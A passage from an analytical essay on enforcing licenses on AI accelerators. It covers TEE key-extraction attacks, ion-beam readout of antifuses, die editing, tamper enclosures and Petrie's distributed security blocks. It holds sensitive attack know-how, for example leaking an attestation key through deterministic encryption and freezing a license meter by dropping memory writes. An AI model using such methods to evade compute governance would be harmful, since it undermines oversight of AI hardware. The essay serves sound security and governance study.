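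Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and can't easily be fixed in software because it exploits the hardware design. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap. It used second-hand electronics to recover SGX's attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The same group then built TEE.fail to attack newer processors, including Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5.

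*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. Until the key changes, identical data at the same address produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognize a value that has appeared there before.

Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an Intel attestation key. The software that signs attestation statements needs a fresh secret number *k* for each signature, as in the ECDSA scheme that Sony misused. To save time, the software prepares a table of intermediate results, then takes a few bits of *k* at a time and looks up the matching entry. With four bits at a time, for example, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* would need 64 lookups. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and saw which one appeared at each lookup, which revealed *k* piece by piece. Anyone who knows *k*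 can compute the private key from a single signature, as in Sony's case, although here the signer had made no mistake.

The Intel machine had a fully trusted, up-to-date status when the researchers extracted its key. With that key they could sign false attestation statements on any processor, for programs with no protection at all, and so fake any number of other machines. The key kept working after they removed the interposer. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

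### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's confidential computing extends a TEE on the host processor to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote customer checks two statements, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement and used a GPU statement from a different computer. This let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads without protection. They did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU or altering its firmware.

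It is hard to stop an attacker from relaying a genuine attestation from another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

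The borrowed attestation wouldn't unlock a GPU under Petrie's design, because each GPU checks its own license and has its own identity. If a hundred GPUs borrowed one chip's attestation, the authority would see the same identity a hundred times. The risk is greater for rules about what a chip computes, such as a ban on large training runs, because evidence about the program would come largely from the host processor, whose attestation the researchers forged.

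*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that could undermine a license more directly. An interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor noticing. The processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't show whether data is current. If a chip kept its license meter in this kind of memory, the owner could hold the meter at 400 hours by dropping every write that would lower it to 399. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The researchers also used it to forge attestation reports on TDX.

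An accelerator's own memory is much harder to reach. It uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor die in the same package, so there is no slot for an interposer. *SecDDR* (2022), a design for protecting ordinary memory modules, calls tampering with the wiring impractical for an earlier kind of stacked memory. Nvidia also encrypts the links between host and GPU and between GPUs. However, *CloakLM* (2026) says that Nvidia's confidential mode controls which programs may read HBM but doesn't encrypt its contents, because encryption would slow down every access. Anyone who tapped the wires to the HBM would therefore find unencrypted data. A designer can avoid this exposure by keeping the meter and the record of used licenses on the main die.

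### Why licensing can't exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

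That position is defensible for an ordinary cloud service. The customer mainly worries about hackers and other tenants, and can choose a provider that guards its buildings and would lose business if its own staff tampered with servers. Chuang and colleagues object that some blockchain networks already rely on TEEs in machines that anyone can own. Researchers often exclude the same attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about AI models, excludes memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs.

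A licensing scheme has to account for physical attacks, because the chip's owner has physical access and is the party the license restrains. If the threat model excludes these attacks by the owner, the remaining attackers are mostly people who don't own the chip and have no license to evade.

An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write. It supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, whereas the server version supports a terabyte, and Intel has discontinued it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. The researchers suggest that customers accept attestation only from machines in places known to be secure. A license authority that did this would depend on the owner's guards unless it posted its own.

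Chipmakers sell physical protection to customers who ask for it. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips belong to a line for embedded devices, so they provide little evidence of how the same protection would affect the speed or cooling of a data-center accelerator.

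### Probing a running chip

An attacker who gets through the chip's package can read signals on the die itself. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes electrical probing, in which the attacker touches an internal wire with a fine probe and reads its signal while the chip runs. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, watching a single data line during the calculation is enough to recover the key for some common kinds of encryption.

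Wires in a modern chip are too small for a probe to touch directly, so attackers use a focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory instrument that can cut and add connections on a chip, to bring a wire's signal up to a larger metal pad. Some chips also have factory test points on the die that lead to the memory. According to *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026), finding out what each test point does often requires reverse engineering the full chip, which is slow and expensive.

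Lasers can read some memory without touching a wire. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020), researchers scanned a microcontroller's working memory with a laser and could tell ones from zeros because the sensitive spots in each cell were in different corners depending on the stored bit. They concluded that their equipment could read any cell in that memory. The microcontroller was an old design with large cells, though, and on a current accelerator the method would lack precision, as laser fault injection does.

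### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

In January 2025, Zonenberg and colleagues at the security firm IOActive showed that an attacker can extract data from antifuses without seeing which ones have been programmed. Theirs was the RP2350 contest entry that recovered the secret with laboratory instruments. Antifuses had a reputation as the safest place on a chip to store a key. Programming one breaks through an insulating layer only about a nanometer thick, and the damage doesn't show up under an ordinary electron microscope.

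Researchers removed the package and the upper wiring, then scanned the exposed antifuse memory with a focused ion beam (FIB). The beam's positive ions leave charge on each metal contact. If the antifuse is programmed, the charge drains away and the contact appears bright. If it is intact, the charge builds up and the contact appears dark. Engineers already used this method, called passive voltage contrast, to find faults in chips. An electron microscope alone showed no contrast because its negative charge switched off the transistors that the current had to drain through.

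Preparing the chip took one day and reading it took a few hours. The team also needed about three days and two practice chips to work out which contact held which bit, but that mapping can be reused for other chips of the same model. A focused ion beam (FIB) machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, though universities rent theirs out by the hour.

The main limit is that two bits share each contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. A dark contact means both bits are 0, while a bright one could mean 01, 10 or 11. Suppose a random 256-bit key shares its contacts with 256 other random bits. About 64 contacts will be dark and reveal their key bits. At each of the other 192, the key bit is 1 with probability two thirds, which leaves about 176 bits of uncertainty in total, too much to guess. But if the other bits are blank, the image shows the entire key,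 and the researchers think it very likely that many real products store keys this way.

As a stopgap, they suggest storing the opposite value in the neighboring bit, so every contact looks bright. But they expect to find ways to read the two bits separately, which would defeat this countermeasure.

The RP2350 uses a 40-nanometer process, many generations older than a current accelerator's. IOActive (2025) says all products that use the same family of antifuse memory on that process are very likely vulnerable. The researchers expect the physics to apply to many other antifuse designs, but they demonstrated it on only this one. An accelerator would be harder to prepare because it has more and finer layers of wiring to remove.

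Even a perfect reading of the antifuses would not remove a license check. Zonenberg and colleagues stress that their attack does not bypass secure boot. The attack also destroys the chip. The public keys in the antifuses are not secret. An owner who extracted a private identity key could sign false attestations, but only as the destroyed chip. The owner couldn't copy that identity into another finished chip, because antifuses change only from 0 to 1 and the other chip already has its own pattern.

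The exception is a secret that all chips share. If every accelerator used the same key to decrypt its firmware, the owner could destroy one chip to extract the key, then decrypt everyone's firmware and search it for bugs. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend giving each device its own key, or using public-key methods that don't need a stored secret.

An attacker can sometimes get the same secrets without a laboratory. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used a firmware flaw to run their own code on the security processor of AMD's Epyc Milan server chips. They then exploited weak access controls on the fuses to read the secret at the root of the chip's attestation. Because the attack used only software, the chip still worked afterwards.

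### Rewiring the die

To remove the license check with a focused ion beam (FIB), the owner would have to change the circuit. One way is to cut the wire that carries the halt signal and connect the receiving end to the voltage that means "run". Another is to alter the comparison that decides whether the boot ROM trusts a public key, so that the chip accepts the owner's firmware. The beam cuts by knocking atoms out of a small spot and adds connections by depositing metal from a gas.

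People have done this kind of work on older chips. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had broken into an Infineon security chip used in PCs, after about six months. He used a focused ion beam (FIB) to get past the protective wiring and then tapped the chip's data lines. Chipmakers also use FIBs to edit their own circuits, so they can test a correction on a real chip before manufacturing a new version. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) lists this among the main uses of FIBs in the industry.

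Whether an owner could do the same to a current accelerator is disputed. The first argument against it is the small size of the chip's features. The *Roadmap* describes the industry's move from 22-nanometer processes in 2012 to 3-nanometer ones by 2022 to 2024. These names no longer correspond to any one measurement, but on the process used for Hopper, the most tightly packed wires are roughly 30 nanometers apart from center to center. The transistors are also three-dimensional, with current flowing through thin upright fins that the control electrode wraps around. A beam that strays slightly can damage several fins.

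The argument that the owner can do this relies on access through the back of the die. Large processors sit face down in their packages, so the wiring faces the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon faces the cooler. An attacker can remove the cooler, thin the silicon and reach the transistors without going through the layers of metal wiring. Infrared light passes through silicon, which helps the attacker find the right place. Protective wire meshes usually cover only the front. The 2020 survey *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* cites work on invasive attacks through the back from as early as 2013, and the *Roadmap* lists editing from the back as an existing use of FIBs.

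Size is still a problem when the attacker works from the back of the chip, because a deeper hole has to be wider. Suppose a hole can be at most ten times as deep as it is wide. A hole through 5 micrometers of remaining silicon would then be at least 500 nanometers wide, enough to span about 17 of the most closely spaced wires. To make a 30-nanometer hole, the attacker would first have to thin the silicon at that spot to 300 nanometers without damaging the transistors just below.

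The attacker may not need to reach the smallest wires. A halt signal that crosses the die probably travels in the upper metal layers, where the wires are much wider. Those layers are farthest from the back of the die, so an attacker working from that side would have to go through a gap between the transistors or reach the signal where it comes down to the transistors. A designer who expects this attack can keep the signal in the dense lower layers.

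The chipmakers' own edits are good evidence that some changes to advanced chips are physically possible, but weaker evidence that an owner could make them. The manufacturer's engineers have the full layout, can choose a convenient spot, and need only a few samples that last long enough for a test. An owner has to find a handful of wires on a die that, in the H100's case, has 80 billion transistors, and may have to steal the design to find them. The edited chip then has to dissipate hundreds of watts for years through thinned silicon.

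No one is known to have publicly demonstrated removing a security check from an accelerator this way. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably edit a few chips, especially if it had the layout, but editing large numbers would be slow. If each chip took a day, ten instruments would need almost three years to edit 10,000 chips. Each edited chip would also carry a permanent mark, although an inspector would have to remove the cooler to see it. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power wiring on the back of the die, which would block much of this route on future chips.

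Editing a single chip could still be worth the effort if the owner used it for research. With the signature check disabled, the owner could run test code on the security processor, read data that the host can't normally access and look for a firmware flaw. An exploit for that flaw would also work on unedited chips.

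## Can an accelerator be sealed against its owner?

An owner must get tools to the silicon to probe or edit a chip, and a manufacturer can put a barrier in the way. In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design, a sealed enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and the separate processor that enforces the rules.

The type of enclosure an accelerator needs depends on its owner. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves proof of an intrusion for inspectors to find, which is enough if inspectors visit and the owner has something to lose, as a cloud company under domestic regulation would. It does nothing against a government that expels the inspectors and opens the chips. Restraining that government requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which senses the intrusion and disables the chip before the intruder reaches the license check.

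### Seals and inspectors

Tamper evidence is easier to build than tamper response because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-center accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. They suggest borrowing from nuclear inspections, which use seals and round-the-clock cameras.

Seals have a poor record, however. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seal, some of them used for critical purposes, and defeated them all with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Defeating a seal means opening and resealing it, or replacing it, without detection. Johnston's later figures covered 244 kinds, and the median defeat took one practiced person less than a minute and a few dollars' worth of tools. Many of the attacks had simple remedies, but inspectors had to know what to look for.

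At a minute per seal, ten people could open and reseal 100,000 enclosures in about a month of working hours. Petrie and Aarne still think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data center unnoticed, and a simple sampling calculation supports them. If an owner has opened 90% of the enclosures and an inspector recognizes only one defeated seal in 20, checking 100 enclosures at random exposes the owner with probability 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.05)^100, or about 99%.

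That figure assumes the inspector's misses are independent. If the owner has found a method that the inspector's test can't detect, a hundred checks are no better than one. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of seal with cameras, as Petrie and Aarne suggest.

### How an enclosure senses an intrusion

*Tamper Resistance*, by Ross Anderson, describes the decades of work that makers of bank security modules have put into tamper response. Early modules powered their key memory through lid switches, so opening the lid erased the keys. Attackers could cut through the casing instead. Manufacturers then buried the electronics in hard epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape it away. In the 1980s IBM wound fine wire through the epoxy and erased the keys if the wire broke. An attacker could still expose the wire without breaking it by slow sandblasting, then connect a bypass around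 the section to be cut.

Modern designs use a conductive mesh, a long zig-zag track that covers the whole enclosure. A circuit measures the track's resistance, which jumps if someone cuts the track and drops if someone bypasses part of it. The drop can be small. If the track is 10 meters long, bypassing one centimeter lowers the resistance by 0.1%. Copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% for each degree Celsius, so warming the mesh by one degree changes the resistance four times as much as the attack does. Designers can compare neighboring tracks at the same temperature, but uneven heating in a data center makes this harder.

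Other sensors measure a track's capacitance, its ability to store charge, which changes when someone brings a metal tool close or removes material nearby. A radio transmitter inside the enclosure can also record how its signal reflects off the walls, a pattern that changes if someone makes a hole or inserts an object. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one radio prototype had used only metal probes. They would add sensors for light, radiation, voltage and temperature, and let each trigger the response independently so that an attacker can't disable the alarm at a single point.

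The sensors need a battery, or the owner could disable them by unplugging the device before opening it. An attacker can also get around them by chilling the device. Below about −20°C, some memory keeps its contents for several seconds without power, long enough to cut through the barrier and read the keys. Better modules therefore treat extreme cold as an attack.

### Keys made from the enclosure itself

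A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery. It converts the random irregularities of a physical object into a number that nobody can easily reproduce. Each time it powers on, the chip could measure the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall and compute a key from them. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the chip computes the wrong key. If the manufacturer has encrypted the firmware with the original key, the chip can't decrypt it and won't start.

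Petrie and Aarne see several problems with this. Computing the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running chip would need active sensors as well. During use, the key travels along internal wires, where a probe might read it. An owner who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it to unlock every opened device.

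A theoretical result from 2012 supports the same conclusion. In *A Theoretical Analysis*, Nithyanand and Solis studied whether a PUF could stop people from copying software on an offline computer. They split a program into *N* blocks and hid the order they run in. At the end of each block, the program sends a challenge to the PUF, and the response determines which block runs next.

An attacker without the PUF has to guess, which takes about (*N* − 1)^*N* trials for *N* blocks, or 3.5 billion for ten. But a wrong guess usually crashes the program, and unless the programmer prevents these crashes, the attacker may be able to use them to succeed in around *N*² trials, or 100 for ten blocks.

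A stronger adversary has temporary access to the genuine PUF, as a buyer of one legal copy would. This adversary can run the program, record each response and write a new version with those responses built in. Nithyanand and Solis concluded that no scheme protects against this adversary without trusted hardware.

The owner of a licensed accelerator is in this stronger position because they can observe a working device. The result concerns PUFs that only answer challenges, so it doesn't rule out an enclosure in which a trusted processor uses the key and never reveals it. But security then depends on the processor and the enclosure, and the PUF only stores the key.

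### Disabling the chip

When a bank's module detects an intrusion, it only needs to erase its keys, because the keys are what a thief wants. An accelerator's owner wants the computing power, and a chip that has lost its keys might still multiply matrices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore includes permanent disablement as an option on top of erasure. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

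- **Antifuses:** The designer spreads thousands or millions of write-once bits through the chip, which works only while they hold the right pattern. The alarm overwrites them. This has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
- **Capacitors:** The device stores charge during normal operation and releases it into critical circuits at a voltage they can't survive. This needs no change to the main die, so it suits existing accelerators.
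- **Nanothermite:** A reactive material on the chip's surface burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

All three need energy at the moment of the intrusion, so an owner could defeat them by waiting for the device's battery to die. Erasure doesn't have this weakness if the keys are in memory that loses its contents without power. A designer could make the chip unable to start without a key stored this way, so that a flat battery would disable it too. But then every battery failure would leave the owner with an accelerator that was permanently unusable, or at least had to go back to the manufacturer.

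A cruder method is to destroy the GPU with small explosive charges. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the abstract of a BSides Las Vegas talk, describes tests on an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100. Four of the eight tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The abstract calls the method effective, but each arrangement was tested only once, which is weak evidence of reliability. Such a product would also need permits, shipping approval and a safe way to dispose of old units, and few data-center operators seem likely to accept it.

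### False alarms

A more sensitive tamper alarm misses fewer attacks but goes off more often by mistake. Vibration, power disturbances and radio interference can all cause false alarms, but *Tamper Resistance* names temperature as the worst problem. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

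Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in cost in typical cases, and 5% if regulation required it. If each chip has its own enclosure and a false alarm destroys the chip, one false alarm per 100 chip-years would destroy 5% of the chips over five years, using up even the higher allowance. One per 1,000 chip-years would destroy 0.5%, which seems tolerable. False alarms with a shared cause are the greater danger, because a cooling failure or power surge could set off thousands at once. An owner who lost a data center this way would have a strong case against the whole scheme.

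A reversible response to tampering would limit the damage from false alarms. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes commercial security modules that lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears it or someone resets the module. Accelerators could lock in the same way, and a licensing authority could send an inspector before unlocking them. But an owner who openly defies the authority could keep trying to break into a locked chip, so the design might lock the chip on weak evidence of tampering and destroy it only when several sensors detect tampering.

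### The record of sealed modules

The best-known grade for such enclosures is level 4 of FIPS 140, the US standard under which the H100 has a level 2 rating. Level 4 requires a protective envelope around the whole module that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the secret keys. The module must also withstand or respond to temperatures and voltages outside its normal range, and the current version, FIPS 140-3, adds protection against fault injection. Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, with level 3 devices often easy for experts to attack. Level 4 tests how well a module protects keys, but not whether a powerful processor stays disabled after its owner opens the case, or how long a state laboratory would need to get in.

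In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a FIPS 140 level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Private Machines' product is closer to an AI server. HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, calls the ENFORCER SRX1 the first cloud-ready server with this certification, but CybersecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER SRX1* describes the certification as ongoing. Both pages refer to the older FIPS 140-2. The US standards agency had planned to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list in September 2026, so the 2025 count may be out of date.

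The most thoroughly studied level 4 device is the IBM 4758, a leading bank module of the early 2000s. Its plastic membrane contained four overlapping zig-zag tracks. IBM embedded the membrane in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting inward could hardly find the tracks, let alone connect to them. Anderson and his students worked on the module from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware.

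Researchers instead got keys out through the module's commands. Its banking software let the host computer create, combine and export keys, and some sequences of permitted commands leaked them. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge demonstrated this on triple-DES keys, which are too long to guess. The software also allowed triple-DES keys with two identical halves, which are only as strong as a single 56-bit key. Bond and Clayton had the module make 16,384 (2^14) of these weak keys. A search of the 2^56 possibilities should then find one of them after about 2^42 trials, whereas finding a particular key would take about 2^55. A hobbyist-grade logic board could complete the shorter search in a day or two. With the key it found, they could make the module export its other keys in a form they could read.

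IBM fixed the flaw, and *Tamper Resistance* describes a later IBM model as otherwise not much changed. The 4758's operating system had a formal proof, but the flaw was in the commands of the application running on top of it. An accelerator accepts many more commands than a bank module, and even a perfect enclosure would not protect against a bug in one of them.

### Removing 1,200 watts

A bank module produces little heat, so its maker can encase it in plastic. A single Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, and its enclosure has to let all of that heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

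One option is to put the barrier between the chip and its cooler. The barrier then adds a temperature difference of

Δ*T* = *P* · *t* / (*k* · *A*)

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the barrier's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* the area of the chip. Assume an area of 16 square centimeters and a barrier a tenth of a millimeter thick. A plastic mesh conducts about 0.3 watts per meter per degree, which gives a difference of 250°C and would destroy the chip. Silicon conducts roughly 400 times as well, so a silicon barrier adds less than 1°C, ignoring the joints between layers.

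AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips have something like this, a sensor die bonded over the whole back of the main die, according to Sugue (2026) in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*. The device won't boot if someone tampers with the sensor die or removes it. A sensor die like this would obstruct the backside attacks that worry chip designers most, and the calculation suggests that heat alone wouldn't rule out using one on an accelerator. But AMD has announced no accelerator with this protection.

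The other option is to seal the cooler inside the enclosure too. Air cooling needs holes, and Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a bank-type module with baffles behind its vents to keep out tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest pushing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar layer, or the liquid could circulate only inside the enclosure and pass its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger in the wall. Nobody could then fix a leak or a failed pump inside the enclosure without breaking the seal.

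### Repairs

Accelerators fail often enough to make a permanent seal expensive. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, and attributed 78% of them to hardware problems. That is about 327 hardware interruptions, or roughly 0.14 per chip per year. The table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes, using the four-chip trays of Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 rack and an assumed price of $30,000 per chip.

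| | Chip | Tray | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators inside | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| Hardware interruptions per year | 0.14 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Value lost if a false alarm destroys everything | $30,000 | $120,000 | $2.2 million |
| Who could add the seal | The chipmaker, during design | A server maker or third party | A data-center builder or third party |
| What stays outside | Board, network and host | Network and other trays | Links to other racks |

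Some interruptions clear after a restart and others come from parts outside the enclosure, so not every interruption requires someone to open it. If one in ten interruptions means a dead accelerator, a rack loses about one accelerator a year, or 7% of its capacity over five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spares so that the rack can keep running without repairs. This is easier in the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's accelerators, where one dead chip disrupts its neighbors' connections. The switches, pumps and power supplies would need spares too.

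If technicians may open the enclosure, they become the main threat. *Tamper Resistance* describes how a maintenance engineer can disable the sensors in a bank's security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Better modules keep batteries and other serviceable parts outside the sealed core. An accelerator maker could also keep fans and power supplies outside, but not the processor or its memory, which Nvidia builds into the same package.

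### Chip, tray or rack?

Sealing the chip itself looks best for a license that only switches a chip on or off. The license check, the meter and the mechanism that halts the chip can all sit on one die, and an attacker would probably need tools like a focused ion beam (FIB) to change them. Each breach also gives the attacker only one accelerator. The maker can add the seal early in production, before anyone can divert unprotected chips.

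A sealed chip would still need to encrypt the data it sends out if the rules covered what it computes. Such encryption is becoming standard. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Sealing chips is slow because it requires the chipmaker's help, and it does nothing for accelerators already sold. A third party could enclose trays or racks much sooner, since these follow common dimensions, but a larger enclosure has more surface to defend, and a single breach exposes everything inside. Petrie and Aarne also suggest combining sealed chips with an outer enclosure, which would make it harder to bring tools near the chip.

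The largest enclosure is the building that houses the chips. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections in a guarded facility. The parts would cost under 1% of the cluster's price, according to an estimate from a three-week study. The proposal is meant to stop hidden communication out of a data center rather than to enforce licenses, and it works only while the owner lets the guards and inspectors stay.

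### Prototypes, and what a state could breach

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems, and a few small groups are working on it. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says the product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to chips, but no independent test is known. Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, says it has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware and raised philanthropic seed funding. Neither is known to have a product in use on a large AI cluster. The products on sale, from IBM, Private Machines and AMD, were made for other purposes.

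Nobody has publicly broken the enclosures of the current IBM and Private Machines devices, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably breach the best enclosures available today. They find the cost per device hard to estimate. Their judgment is based on public literature, and they mention rumors of more advanced US government work.

Secrecy makes the question harder to settle. Neither company publishes much about its defenses, and Petrie and Aarne suspect this is because hiding the design is part of the protection. Such secrecy may be acceptable to a bank that trusts its supplier. A government that has to rely on enclosures around a rival's chips would want to examine the design and take samples apart, and the rival would want the same access. Both would then have the knowledge and practice units needed to look for a way in.

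## Would thousands of separate checks on one chip be harder to defeat?

Petrie's second design, published in September 2025 as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, relies on thousands of separate license checks rather than an enclosure that keeps the owner's tools out. It spreads small circuits called security blocks across the accelerator's die. Each block checks licenses on its own and controls a small but necessary part of the chip, so disabling a few checks gains the owner nothing. The check is wired into the circuit, so new firmware can't remove it. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret, billion-dollar private project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats a government as the harder case.

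### How a security block works

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and holds back its part of the chip.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. A controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs a license for each number, and the owner loads the licenses.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid and the license matches the block's own number, the block increases its allowance.
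5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block's logic stops until another license arrives.

An old license won't work, as with the random requests in Petrie's firmware design. The authority also never has to send an "off" signal, which couldn't reliably reach a hidden chip with no network connection.

A block could control part of an adder, or a switch that sends data left if an address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Petrie would put the transistors for this logic right beside those of the license check, so that tampering with the check risks breaking the logic.

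He argues that this reverses the usual problem in security, where the defender must stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to succeed. In one place he says the attacker must get past every block, and in another a majority. The number actually needed depends on the layout. An H100 has 132 processing cores, so 10,000 blocks spread evenly would put about 76 in each. Suppose a core works only if all 76 of its blocks allow it. If the owner defeats 90% of the blocks at random, each core has a 0.9^76 chance of working, or about 1 in 3,000, so the chip is useless. At 99%, nearly half the cores work, and the owner could run software on those alone. With this layout, the owner therefore has to defeat almost all of the blocks, but not every one.

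### Checking the published figures

Petrie's estimate of the size holds up. A compact circuit for ECDSA signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds about 70, and he rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

His estimate of the chance that a random number repeats contains a small error. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of use. That makes 3.65 × 10^12 licenses, but he states 36 × 10^12, which would need about 10,000 blocks per chip. Even with the larger count, a truly random 128-bit number would match one from an earlier license with a negligible probability of 36 × 10^12 / 2^128, or about 10^−25.

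The number of signatures is more of a problem. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licenses a day, an authority would have to sign two billion licenses a day for 100,000 chips. An LMS key with 20 levels would run out after licensing about 100 chips once. The authority could instead combine all of a chip's numbers in a hash tree and sign only the root, but each block would then need a circuit for checking hashes.

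Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block may not be enough once designers add glitch detectors, calculations that always take the same time, and random masking, which hides secrets from anyone measuring the chip's power use. He bases this on how much circuitry such protections take up in smartcards and payment terminals. The main design doesn't need masking or constant timing, because these protect secrets, and a block that only checks public-key signatures has none. It does need glitch detectors, but the chip has room for larger blocks. If the protections made each block five times as large, 10,000 of them would take 2.5% of the transistors.

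Quantum-resistant signatures could require more transistors. An ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes. Unless the circuit can process the signature in pieces, holding it in ordinary on-chip memory takes about 160,000 transistors, four times as many as Petrie's whole block.

### Blocks that use other methods

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that a flaw in one method doesn't unlock everything.

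| Kind of block | What makes each request new | What the license contains |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | A random number | A public-key signature |
| No random numbers | The block's identity and a license counter | A public-key signature |
| No public-key cryptography | A random number | A code made with a secret key shared with the authority |
| No cryptography | Randomly chosen positions in a stored list of secret bits | The bits at those positions |

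The version without random numbers records each license by writing an antifuse bit. One license a day for five years needs about 1,800 bits per block, and Petrie allows 2,000. Writing a bit takes a high voltage, probably supplied by a circuit that several blocks share. Petrie concedes that an attacker might disable that circuit. The counter would then stop advancing and an old license would keep working, unless each block checked that the bit had changed before it increased the allowance.

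The version without public-key cryptography uses AES, a standard encryption method, with a different 256-bit key in each block. Petrie says a protected AES circuit takes up 20 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer process. That must be a mistake, because a single gate takes up most of a square micrometer on that process and AES needs thousands. His conclusion still holds, since even 10,000 gates per block would make these blocks about as large as the main design. The larger drawback is that the authority must keep a copy of every key. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the keys would fit in 320 gigabytes, and a thief who copied them could license every chip.

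The version without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and requests 50 of them at a time. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. The owner would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and guess the rest, which he puts at 2^25 guesses, or about a year at one per second. But if the block requests new positions after each wrong guess, the owner benefits from requests that happen to contain many known bits. With half the bits known, the owner gets each requested bit right with probability 0.75 and all 50 right with probability 0.75^50, or once in 1.8 million tries, which takes about 20 days. Random requests would overlap and reveal only about 39% of the bits, raising the wait to around two years, although an owner who restarts the chip to get requests for unseen bits could learn closer to half the bits.

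### Thousands of blocks on one power supply

If a glitch defeats one block with probability *p*, and the blocks fail independently, it defeats *k* blocks at once with probability *p*^*k*. With *p* = 1/1,000 and *k* = 10,000, that is one chance in 10^30,000.

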